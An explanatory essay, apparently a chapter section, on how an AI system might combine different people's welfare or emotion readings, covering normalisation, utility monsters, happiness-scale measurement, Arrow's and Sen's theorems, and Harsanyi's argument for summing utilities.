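Without such anchors, engineers can normalise each person's numbers, or rescale them by a common rule, before combining them. The simplest rule sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, and keeps the relative positions of the rest. Dev's values of 1, 4 and 5 become 0, 0.75 and 1. Ana's 10, 8 and 5 become 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben and Chloe each get 1, 0.5 and 0.

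The totals are then 3 for A, 2.35 for B and 1 for C, so the sum still picks A. Maximin now picks B instead of C, because B is the only option that gives nobody a 0. Offsets and stretches no longer matter, because a polite Dev and an expressive Dev end up with the same three numbers. But the rescaling also removes real differences in level. Ana's tolerable 5 under C and Dev's miserable 1 under A both become 0.

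People usually defend range normalisation by arguing that it gives everyone an equal say. Hibbard (2014) makes a version of this argument in a book on ethical AI. He imagines a powerful AI that models every living person, has each model rate a possible future between 0 and 1, and averages the ratings. He compares the 0-to-1 limit to the democratic principle of "one person, one vote". Hibbard concedes that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values", but he argues that if people's values could not be combined, the AI could serve only one person, who would in effect be a dictator.

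The threat of dictatorship shows that an AI needs some way to combine people's values, but it doesn't show that the AI should add them. It could instead use maximin or let people vote on rankings. The comparison with voting is also inexact, because Hibbard limits people's values to a fixed range without rescaling them to fill it. Someone who rates every future between 0.4 and 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale. Hibbard accepts the extreme case, in which a person who gives every future the same value has no effect on the choice.

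Full range normalisation fixes that, but it uses only each person's ratings of their best and worst options. Suppose Ana rates five of ten options at 1 and the other five at 0, while Ben rates one at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but Ana has much more influence over a choice between two options picked at random, because her ratings of the two usually differ by 1, while Ben's are usually the same.

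Variance normalisation shifts each person's numbers so that their average is 0, then divides them by their standard deviation, which makes everyone's variance equal to 1. This would more than double Ben's weight relative to Ana's. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended this method in 2020 as the better way to give everyone an equal say, focusing on the related problem of a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In the example with Dev, the sum favours A and maximin favours B, as they do under the range method.

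Both methods make the result depend on which options are on the list. For example, an option D that gives Ana, Ben and Chloe 0 and Dev 3 is worse for all four than B, so nobody would propose it. But adding D to the list lengthens the ranges of Ana, Ben and Chloe, so the difference between A and B counts for less on their scales. The range-normalised totals become 3.00 for A and 3.11 for B, and the choice switches to B, as it also does under variance normalisation.

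Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for control engineers, give a similar example and point out that it invites manipulation, because whoever changes an irrelevant option can change the choice between the others. They would allow a rule to depend on an extra outcome only if the designer chooses it deliberately, such as for a fixed benchmark. People can also manipulate the result through their own answers. With D on the list, Ana could get A chosen again by claiming that B is as bad for her as D. Variance normalisation penalises such exaggeration more, because it shrinks the other differences on her scale, but here the lie works under either method.

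A more basic objection is that people do not always have equal amounts at stake. When there are only two options and no one is indifferent between them, both methods turn the sum into a majority vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would each get 7 from lunch at a Thai restaurant and 6.5 from lunch at an Italian one. Dev, who is allergic to peanuts, would get 1 from the Thai restaurant and 7 from the Italian one. The true totals are 22 for the Thai restaurant and 26.5 for the Italian, but after normalisation the Thai restaurant wins by three to one. Equal influence is a good principle for elections, where citizens have reasons to insist on it even if some care more than others, but a poor one for choosing a restaurant when one person has much more at stake.

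### The utility monster

If some people really do gain more than others, a rule that adds up unnormalised welfare faces an objection from Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more welfare from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Maximising the sum would require everyone to sacrifice everything to it. Dev would be a small utility monster if his true values, and not just his expressions, were more than seven times those in the table. C would then have the highest sum, although it would leave the other three people with 13 fewer points than under A.

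Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that nobody can really imagine such a creature, because its life would have to be millions of times more worth living than an ordinary one to deserve all of humanity's resources. His reply is a reason to distrust our intuitions about the extreme case, but it does not show that adding up welfare would give the right answer in that case. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have since argued that digital minds might get much more welfare from a given amount of resources than humans can, which would make a less extreme version of the creature more plausible.

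Utilitarians can also accept the conclusion and try to explain why it seems so bad. Most people think that one person should give up a small comfort to spare another great pain, so large gains to one person can sometimes justify losses to others. The monster may seem different because it is already very well off while its victims become wretched. If so, people are objecting to a rule that ignores who is worse off, and favouring the worse off partly answers them. Under maximin, a monster that is already doing well gets nothing at others' expense. But maximin could give everyone's resources to a person who is, in Hibbard's words, "inconsolably dissatisfied", even if they improved that person's life only slightly.

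Normalisation prevents the monster from dominating the decision, because it makes the gap between the monster's best and worst scores no larger than anyone else's. But it also gives Dev's allergy only as much weight as a minor preference.

A system that reads faces or voices has a more ordinary version of this problem. It would get the same readings from a man whose feelings are eight times as strong as other people's and from a man who has ordinary feelings but expresses them eight times as strongly, and the second is much more common. So even a convinced utilitarian designer has a good practical reason to limit how much one person's readings can change the total, unless there is separate evidence, such as an allergy, that this person has more at stake.

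### Which of two groups is happier on average

Averaging over thousands of people may not remove every difficulty in comparing them. Economists who use surveys to compare the average happiness of two groups have found a problem that remains even if everyone uses the scale in exactly the same way.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Group Y | 30% | 30% | 40% |

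If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1.0 for X and 1.1 for Y. But the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" may be twice as large as the next one. The scores should then be 0, 2 and 3, which makes the averages 1.9 for X and 1.8 for Y. The survey answers fit both sets of scores equally well, so they cannot show which group is happier on average.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that nearly all comparisons of average happiness have this defect. The answers also don't show how happiness varies among people who choose the same one. Without assumptions about that variation, researchers using a three-point scale can be sure that group A is happier than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one.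 Real groups almost never meet these conditions.

Researchers usually get round the problem by assuming that happiness $h$ follows a bell curve in each group, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Bond and Lang show that this works only if the groups have exactly the same $\sigma$. Otherwise, replacing $h$ with $e^{ch}$, or with $-e^{-ch}$, for a suitable positive $c$ reverses the ranking. Both conversions keep everyone in the same order, so they fit the answers just as well. In the first case the average becomes

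$$\exp\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right),$$

which rises with the spread as well as the mean. For example, take a group with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$ and another with $\mu = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 1.2$. The first has the higher average on the original scale, but the second overtakes it once $c$ exceeds 0.45. For the first group, happiness would have to be as skewed as American incomes for $c$ to reach 1.29, so a much milder skew is enough.

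In an appendix to the article, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this to nine well-known areas of research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None of the findings held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, though some took a stronger skew to reverse than others. For example, average happiness in the United States appears to have fallen slightly as national income rose. This trend disappears at a $c$ of about 0.68 (with a left skew), but the opposite trend is not statistically significant at the 5% level until $c$ reaches about 2.25.

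One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. Converting scores to another scale that keeps people in the same order leaves the same person in the middle, so the group with the higher median still has the higher median. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) develops this approach, and *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that researchers can reinterpret many existing estimates as medians, since the mean and median of a bell curve are the same. But a median does not change if the unhappiest tenth of a group becomes much unhappier, so it cannot replace the average when the aim is to maximise total welfare.

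Another reply uses response times. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) builds on the observation that people answer faster when the answer is clearer to them. Someone who feels wonderful will choose "happy" over "unhappy" faster than someone near the borderline. Response times therefore contain information about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. If, at every moment after the question is asked, a larger share of group A than of group B has answered "happy" and a smaller share has answered "unhappy", then A is happier on average on every scale that ranks people's happiness in the same order.

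Liu and Netzer tested this in an online survey of about 8,000 people, who answered each question and then a follow-up that asked them to be more precise. In all 28 comparisons, people whose follow-up answers were more extreme had answered the first question faster on average, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level in 25 of them. The method could rank every pair of groups compared by their satisfaction with work and social life, but only some pairs by overall happiness. It could not rank any groups when the questions had three possible answers, because a slow "neither" may come from someone who is nearly happy or nearly unhappy. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, extend the approach to other questions, such as whether extra income adds less happiness the richer people are.

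Much of the disagreement comes down to which conversions are plausible. Bond and Lang treat a happiness distribution that resembles the distribution of income as no less reasonable than a bell curve. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, instead asked people how they use the scale. In April 2026, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then placed the eleven points along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured the unevenness of the gaps as

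$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation}},$$

so $C$ is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, which means that most people used the scale fairly evenly. In the example of groups X and Y, the ranking reverses once the lower gap takes up more than 60% of the scale, where $C$ is 0.2. That is only slightly above the average (though on a scale with fewer points), so nobody should put much trust in a ranking like this one.

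Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses of 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results changed direction under some plausible spacing of the answers, and about 60% did so if any spacing was allowed. The most precise findings were much safer. Among results that were originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% remained significant at the 5% level under any spacing. So Bond and Lang are right that the numbers alone do not settle these questions, but evidence about how people use scales settles many of them in practice. (Kaiser and Lepinteur consider variation within a single answer a minor problem, because asking for life satisfaction on a continuous scale gave nearly the same results.)

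The relative sizes of effects were less reliable. For instance, the income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially even with plausible spacings. This is a problem for adding up welfare, because the sum often depends on whether one person's gain is larger than several other people's losses, and knowing the direction of each change is not enough to determine that.

Different people may still use the scale differently. Bond and Lang note that with a three-point scale, we cannot tell whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. Where the surveys had more categories, Bond and Lang tested whether groups used the same cut-offs between them and rejected this in every case, though the test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a skewed version of one. Liu and Netzer assume common cut-offs, so their use of response times does not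 solve this problem.

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measures differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people rate the same thing differently, the difference shows how they use the scale. The method estimates a "shifter" and a "stretcher" for each person, which correspond to Dev's offset and stretch. In a sample of about 3,350 people, scale use differed substantially, and the differences were related to demographic characteristics.

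That last finding limits how far averaging can help. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) examines what researchers can learn when everyone reports differently, provided that the differences are unrelated to the cause they are studying. A randomised trial meets this condition because chance decides who gets the treatment, but a comparison of old people with young people may not meet it. A system that has to choose between Dev's comfort and Ana's has only two people to compare, so it needs something like the calibration questions.

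### Matching the rule to the data

Two recent guides for engineers, written by overlapping teams, recommend choosing an aggregation rule according to the comparisons that the data support. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) and a guide by Hall and colleagues both discuss shared resources such as water, roads and electricity. They express everything as costs to minimise, but the advice is the same for welfare. That advice relies on theorems from social choice theory that connect each kind of comparison to particular rules.

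| Comparisons that the data support | Recommended rule |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off than whom, but not by how much | Maximin |
| Gains and losses within each person only | Nash product: multiply everyone's gains over a benchmark outcome |
| Gains and losses between people | Sum, with weights if some people have stronger claims |
| Both gains and levels between people | Average welfare with an adjustment for inequality, which allows mixtures of the sum and maximin |

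Irrigation is an example of the second row. A regulator cannot easily compare what a litre of water is worth to farmers who grow different crops. Shilov and colleagues assume that farmer $i$ gains $q_i x_i$ from an amount $x_i$ of water, where $q_i$ is unknown, and has water rights $c_i$. The benchmark is receiving no water, so the rule maximises $\prod_i (q_i x_i)^{c_i}$. The unknown $q_i$ multiply this product by the same factor for every allocation, so they don't affect the choice, and each farmer gets water in proportion to $c_i$. Many places already divide water this way.

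This rule also makes the same choice under both of Dev's distortions. If the benchmark is an outcome where all four people have 0, the products of their gains are 810 for A, 1,568 for B and 625 for C, so the rule picks B. Subtracting Dev's benchmark reading removes an offset, and a stretch multiplies all three products by the same factor.

But the result then depends heavily on the benchmark. If Ana, Ben and Chloe would each have 4 in the benchmark and Dev 0, the products become 150, 144 and 5, and the rule picks A. Water has a fairly natural benchmark, but for four people who share an office, the benchmark could be the current temperature, no heating at all, or whatever they would settle on without the system, and each choice would favour someone.

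The guides also warn against reading too much into a total. With the true numbers, A's sum of 29 is 11.5% higher than B's 26. That percentage is meaningless if people's gains can be compared but their levels cannot, because adding 5 to all of Dev's values lowers it to 9.7% without changing what anyone gains or loses. The increase in the total from B to A is still half the increase from C to B.

Engineers rarely observe welfare itself, so Hall and colleagues ask when a measurable substitute is good enough. For the sum, if the possible outcomes are varied enough, the substitute must equal the true values multiplied by the same positive factor for everyone, apart from added constants. The Nash product has a looser requirement. Each person's measured gain can equal $\lambda_i \Delta_i^{\alpha}$, where $\Delta_i$ is the true gain, $\lambda_i$ is a scale factor that can differ between people, and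 $\alpha$ is a positive exponent that can curve the scale but must be the same for everyone.

The guidance is more useful for rejecting rules than for choosing one. An engineer who adds up emotion readings from different people's faces has to defend the assumption that a point is worth the same on each face, and often won't be able to. But deciding how far people's estimates can be compared is partly a moral decision. In a traffic example, Shilov and colleagues say that minutes of delay are fully comparable because everyone has 24 hours in a day. They also say that one could treat the delays as incomparable, because long-distance commuters may have accepted longer journeys in return for larger homes. Both descriptions are reasonable but lead to different rules, so an engineer could choose the description that permits the rule they prefer. Hall and colleagues ask designers to state in the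 specification which comparisons they assume, which at least lets other people object.

Emotion estimates may not meet even the Nash product's requirement that a larger reading for Dev reflect a larger gain for him, in a regular way. Many emotion classifiers instead output a confidence, as did the models that estimated whether a person wanted more heat. That confidence can rise from 60% to 90% just because somebody turned on a light.

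## What the theorems on aggregation prove

The engineers' guides rely on proofs that go back to Arrow's theorem of 1951. Arrow considered a planner who knows only how each person ranks the options.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting, the obvious way to combine rankings, can fail even when only three people vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing a holiday together.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
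|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Beach | City | Mountains |
| Ben | City | Mountains | Beach |
| Chloe | Mountains | Beach | City |

Ana and Chloe prefer the beach to the city, Ana and Ben prefer the city to the mountains, and Ben and Chloe prefer the mountains to the beach. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. A system that compared two options at a time and kept the winner would choose the mountains if it began with the beach and the city, but the beach if it began with the city and the mountains.

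Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents them, his conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings. With three people and three options there are 2,197 combinations, including those with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
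- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives options points for their places in people's rankings, always produces a ranking, but it violates the independence condition.

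The proof shows that the first four conditions make someone a dictator. A set of people is decisive if the group ranking puts one option above another whenever everyone in the set prefers it. The Pareto condition makes the set of all people decisive. The rest of the proof shrinks this set to one person in two steps.

The first step shows that power over one pair of options extends to every other pair. Suppose the group ranking puts the beach above the city whenever Ana prefers the beach and everyone else prefers the city. Suppose also that Ana ranks the beach first, the city second and the mountains third, while everyone else ranks the city first. The group ranking then puts the beach above the city by assumption, and the city above the mountains because everyone does, so it must put the beach above the mountains. By independence, the group's ranking of the beach and the mountains depends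 only on how each person ranks those two. The example doesn't specify how the others rank them, so the group ranking puts the beach above the mountains whenever Ana does, whatever the others prefer. Repeating the argument extends her power to every pair, and the argument also works for a set of people in Ana's place.

The second step splits any decisive set with more than one member in two. It gives one part Ana's ranking from the table, the other part Ben's, and everyone outside the set Chloe's. Both parts prefer the city to the mountains, so the group ranking puts the city above the mountains. If the group ranking also puts the beach above the mountains, only Ana's part has that preference, so by the first step that part is decisive on its own. Otherwise, the beach is no higher than the mountains, so it is below the city. Only Ben's part has that preference, so Ben's part is decisive. Either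 way, a smaller set is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive person.

A dictator in this sense may have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who copies the preferences of whoever sits nearest to him. On a committee of three he is always in the majority, so majority voting always agrees with him, even though he is only following someone else. The word "dictator" fits better when the rule has to handle every combination of rankings, because the dictator then prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

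Some decisions don't need such a general rule. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of people never cycles if each person has an ideal temperature and likes a setting less the further it is from that ideal. An AI setting a shared thermostat may therefore avoid the problem of cycles, which an AI planning a group holiday has to deal with. Relaxing the requirement of a full ranking is less promising. Allan Gibbard found that if ties need not be consistent with one another, the rules that meet the other conditions give power to an oligarchy, a group whose members get whatever they all want and can each veto what others want.

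### Numbers on private scales

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it does not by itself rule out combining welfare numbers. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the same impossibility holds for welfare numbers if nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's.

Under independence, a rule can compare A and B using only the numbers each person gives them. Dev gives them 1 and 4. His scale is private, so shifting or stretching it changes nothing, and 1 and 4 carry the same information as 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. They show only that Dev prefers B. The planner would need a third option to show that one of Dev's gains is larger than another, and independence forbids using one. The numbers therefore provide no more usable information than rankings, and Arrow's proof applies again.

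Range normalisation uses the other options to compare A and B, so adding option D could reverse their order. It avoids Arrow's result by dropping independence altogether. The Nash product departs less from independence, because it uses only one fixed benchmark besides the two options being compared. According to Hall and colleagues, without the exception for that benchmark, the only continuous rules left for such data would be dictatorships.

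The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a fixed zero point that means the same for everyone also makes non-dictatorial rules possible. In an emotion-reading system, zero might be a neutral mood. A rule could, for example, rank options by how many people are above zero and let one person's preferences break ties. This rule meets Arrow's conditions, but it is crude because it treats someone in slight discomfort like someone in agony.

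### When gains or levels can be compared

In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers study what becomes possible once the planner can compare people. They first suppose that gains and losses are comparable between people but levels are not. They keep independence, use the stronger Pareto condition, and add anonymity, meaning it doesn't matter who has which numbers. The only rule that satisfies all these conditions is the sum.

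To see why, suppose a change takes Ana from 8 to 5 and Dev from 1 to 4, and affects nobody else. If levels aren't comparable, adding 4 to all of Dev's numbers doesn't change how the outcomes rank. Dev then goes from 5 to 8 while Ana goes from 8 to 5. They have swapped places, so under anonymity the two outcomes are equally good. Ana's loss of three points therefore cancels Dev's gain of three. If Dev gained slightly more, the Pareto condition would make the change an improvement. A series of such exchanges connects any two outcomes with the same total, so only the total matters.

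People who care about equality will object to the added 4, because it hides that Dev started much worse off than Ana. D'Aspremont and Gevers say that the sum ignores how welfare is distributed because of this assumption about the data. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use the sum if levels are incomparable, but it doesn't justify ignoring levels that a planner can compare.

The result also depends on anonymity. According to Roberts (2006) in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, the rules that remain without it are weighted sums, in which some people can count for more than others.

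If the planner can compare levels but not gains, similar conditions lead to the leximin rule. Leximin works like maximin, but it breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. If one option gives four people 5 each, and another gives three of them 5 and the fourth 9, maximin ranks the two equally, while leximin ranks the second higher.

The result that leximin is the only rule left needs two more conditions. People whose welfare is the same under every option must not affect how the rule ranks the options. The rule also must not be leximax, the reverse of leximin, which always favours the best-off.

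The rule has to be so extreme because the planner can't tell large changes from small ones. Suppose one change raises Dev from 1 to 1.1 and lowers Ana from 10 to 2, while another raises Dev from 1 to 7 and lowers Ana from 8 to 7.5. Dev is below Ana before and after both changes. A rule that uses only the order of the levels must treat the two changes alike, so if it counts the second as an improvement, it must count the first as one too. Leximin would count the first change as an improvement even if a thousand other people also fell from 10 to 2.

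Roberts describes a wider family of rules for welfare levels that can be compared between people. Each rule ranks options by the welfare of the person at a fixed position, counting from the worst off. With five people, the position could be third from the bottom, which is the median. If the rule must give people with lower welfare at least as much weight as those with higher welfare, the position has to be the lowest, and the rule is maximin.

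When both gains and levels of welfare can be compared between people, many more rules are possible, but they still ignore some things that might matter. Suppose a rule treats welfare levels of 10 and 10 for two people as exactly as good as 8 and 14. Roberts points out that it must then treat 10 and 10 as equal to 9 and 12, and to 6 and 18, because these comparisons differ from the first only in the unit and zero point of the welfare scale. The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also cannot treat people differently depending on whether they are all destitute or all rich, since adding the same number to everybody's welfare changes no comparison.

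These theorems limit what a rule may depend on if certain comparisons are meaningless. Roberts observes that an engineer who hasn't measured something is in a different position. The amount by which Dev's polite smile inflates his readings is a real quantity, even if nobody knows it. The engineer can estimate it, or assign probabilities to its possible values, and choose a rule that uses this information. This weakens the advice to match the rule to the available comparisons. It would be odd to adopt maximin just because nobody had yet measured people's gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers also doubt that leximin would need much less information in practice than rules that compare gains, because they think that anyone who can compare levels can probably compare gains too.

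All these rules also ignore everything except welfare. This follows from a result that Hammond states in a note on a 1980 paper by Roberts. If a rule handles every possible set of welfare numbers, satisfies independence, and treats two options as equal whenever each person fares equally well under both, then only the welfare numbers can affect its ranking. Suppose a system could cheer up a grieving widow with or without asking her first, and she would fare equally well either way. The rule would have to treat the two options as equally good. Anyone who thinks her consent matters in itself has to reject one of the conditions, most naturally the last.

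Even the weak Pareto condition can conflict with personal rights. In an example of Sen's, Prude most wants nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide about his own reading, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition creates a cycle. People may reasonably want a system to respect such rights even if everyone would accept a trade that ignored them.

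### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Harsanyi (1955) derived a weighted sum differently, from choices between gambles. His argument uses expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had formalized. If a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

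One of these consistency requirements is that if Dev prefers X to Y, he also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Economists call this independence, but it is different from Arrow's independence condition. Another requirement, continuity, implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than another.

The utilities come from the preferences. We can set Dev's utility at 0 for A and 1 for C. If he is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of A, his utility for B is 0.75.

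The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory.
2. The group's ranking of gambles obeys it too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group ranking treats them as equally good.
4. Therefore the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant: $W = \sum_i w_i u_i + c$.

Suppose X gives Ana a utility of 1 and Dev 0, Y gives Ana 0 and Dev 1, and Z gives both of them 0.5 for certain. A fair coin toss between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. By the Pareto premise, the toss and Z must then be tied in the group ranking. By the second premise, the toss is worth the average of $W(X)$ and $W(Y)$, so $W(Z)$ must equal that average. $W(Z)$ therefore cannot be any higher to reflect Z's greater equality.

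The general proof works the same way. The Pareto premise implies that the group's utility depends only on the individuals' utilities, so $W = F(u_1, \ldots, u_n)$. Individual utilities and group utility both average over the outcomes of a gamble, so for any two lists of utilities $u$ and $v$ and any probability $p$,

$$F(pu + (1-p)v) = pF(u) + (1-p)F(v).$$

A function with this property cannot curve anywhere, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. With the stronger Pareto condition, all the weights can be positive.

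The theorem allows unequal weights. A group ranking that multiplies Ana's utility by 0.99 and Dev's by 0.01 satisfies every premise. The premises also don't give equal weights a clear meaning, because doubling all of Dev's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged but halves the weight needed for the same result. To choose the weights, someone still has to compare Ana's utilities with Dev's.

The original theorem also takes one set of preferences as given, so the weights can change if people's preferences change. Mongin (1994) restated it for many possible sets of utilities, which connects it to the framework used by Sen and by d'Aspremont and Gevers. In that framework, adding a condition of equal treatment makes the weights equal. According to Mongin, the restatement answers at least one of Sen's major objections to the original argument.

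Harsanyi thought that equal weights needed no additional ethical assumption. According to *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he held that a person's impersonal preferences, if rational, must follow the average of everyone's utilities. A person forms these preferences by choosing as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. But the equal chances make the weights equal, so people who think that some interests should count for more can refuse to reason this way. The chooser must also be able to compare being Ana with being Dev, which brings back the problem of putting their utilities on one scale.

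### A fair chance at one medicine

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the group's ranking must obey expected utility theory. Suppose Ana and Dev equally need a medicine, but there is only one indivisible dose. Giving it to Ana is just as good as giving it to Dev. The requirement about mixtures then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ana outright. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Dev a chance.

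Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists are not exempt from the standards of rational choice that apply to everyone else. To see the problem such an exemption might cause, suppose the coin comes up in Ana's favour. The planner can now give her the medicine or toss again, and a planner who always prefers tossing would never hand it over.

Diamond's supporters can answer that Dev has already had his chance, so there is no reason to toss again. That is a good answer, but it counts the history as part of the outcome, because it treats losing after a fair toss as different from losing without one. If the two are separate outcomes, the toss can come higher in the group ranking without violating expected utility theory.

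This solution can conflict with the Pareto premise instead. If Dev cares about getting a fair chance, his utility can include that, so people who value fairness only for its effects on people can accept Harsanyi's premises. But if the toss makes no difference to how anyone fares and the group ranking still places it higher, then one option ranks above another when everyone is indifferent between them. People who value fairness for its own sake therefore have to give up one of the premises.

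### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Another objection is that the theorem is mathematically sound but does not support utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences between gambles, and the theorem does not show that they measure how well a person's life is going. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote Sen's complaint that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities". John Weymark later formalized the complaint, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls it "the standard objection".

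Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100, and everyone is so cautious that their utility is the square root of their welfare. One option gives Ana 100 and Dev 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total welfare is higher under the first option, at 100 against 72. But total utility is higher under the second, at 12 against 10, so the second option ranks higher by Harsanyi's sum. This rule gives priority to people with less welfare, so a critic of utilitarianism could accept the whole theorem and keep that priority.

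*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "welfare" ever had a precise scale of its own. Earlier utilitarians could say one life was better than another but had no agreed way to say how much better. If welfare had no such scale, using preferences between gambles to define one makes the old theory precise rather than replacing one quantity with another.

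This defence works well if there is no other scale. It is less convincing to a hedonist who thinks that one hour of pain can be twice as bad as another, whatever gambles the person would accept. Two people with the same pains and pleasures could have different attitudes to risk, and their utilities would then differ even though their welfare was the same.

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead imagine an observer who already ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare in the classical sense, and ask what Harsanyi's premises add. When the outcomes are varied enough, total classical welfare and Harsanyi's weighted sum can give the same ranking only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare, which rules out the square-root example. The result shows what utilitarians must believe about risk if they accept Harsanyi's premises. But it is not an independent argument for utilitarianism,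 because someone who doesn't already favour the sum can reject the starting point.

Another reply comes from measurement theory, which studies when numbers represent real quantities. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) credits Broome and Mathias Risse with noticing a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still finds their proposal inadequate as a moral defence of Harsanyi's conclusion. The objection therefore remains serious unless welfare has no scale apart from people's preferences about risk.

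### When people disagree about the probabilities

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that the theorem applies only when probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them. Suppose Ana and Dev are deciding whether to see a film that is either a comedy or a horror film. Staying home would give each of them 0. The comedy would give Ana +2 and Dev −3, and the horror film would give Ana −3 and Dev +2.

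Ana is 80% sure the film is the comedy, and Dev is 80% sure it is the horror film. Each expects a utility of +1 from going, so both want to go. But their combined utility is −1 whichever film it is. An AI that gives them equal weight has to rank staying at home higher, whatever probability it assigns to the comedy, so it overrules a preference they share. Unequal weights could avoid the conflict here, but when people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, only a ranking that follows a single person, like the dictator in Arrow's theorem, can satisfy all the premises for every gamble.

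The natural response is to apply the Pareto premise only when people agree on the probabilities. This restriction seems right for the film, since Ana and Dev agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about what is showing. If they looked up the programme, one of them would want to stay at home. The restriction is harder to accept when nobody can look up the answer, because the AI would have to use its own estimate to overrule a unanimous choice.

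### The argument for building an AI that adds

Some writers on AI alignment have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI acting for humanity should add up people's utilities. One example is the LessWrong forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post says that readers who dislike adding utilities because of utility monsters had "better learn to like it".

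According to the post, any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that everyone thinks is worse. In the earlier example, X gives Ana 1 and Dev 0, and Y gives Ana 0 and Dev 1. An AI that values equality highly might prefer giving both of them 0.49 for certain to tossing a coin between X and Y. But the toss gives each of them an expected 0.5, so both would rather have the toss.

This is a real drawback, but the agreement lasts only until the coin lands. Everyone knows that one of them will end up with 0, and that person would then wish that the AI had chosen equality. An egalitarian can reasonably say that a planner who knows somebody will do very badly shouldn't ignore this just because nobody yet knows who it will be. So the argument works only against people who judge options by everyone's prospects rather than by how people end up.

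The post also holds that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that their utilities already reflect this aversion. Sen's objection applies here too, because how much risk Ana would take with her own life doesn't by itself settle how much she should lose to help Dev.

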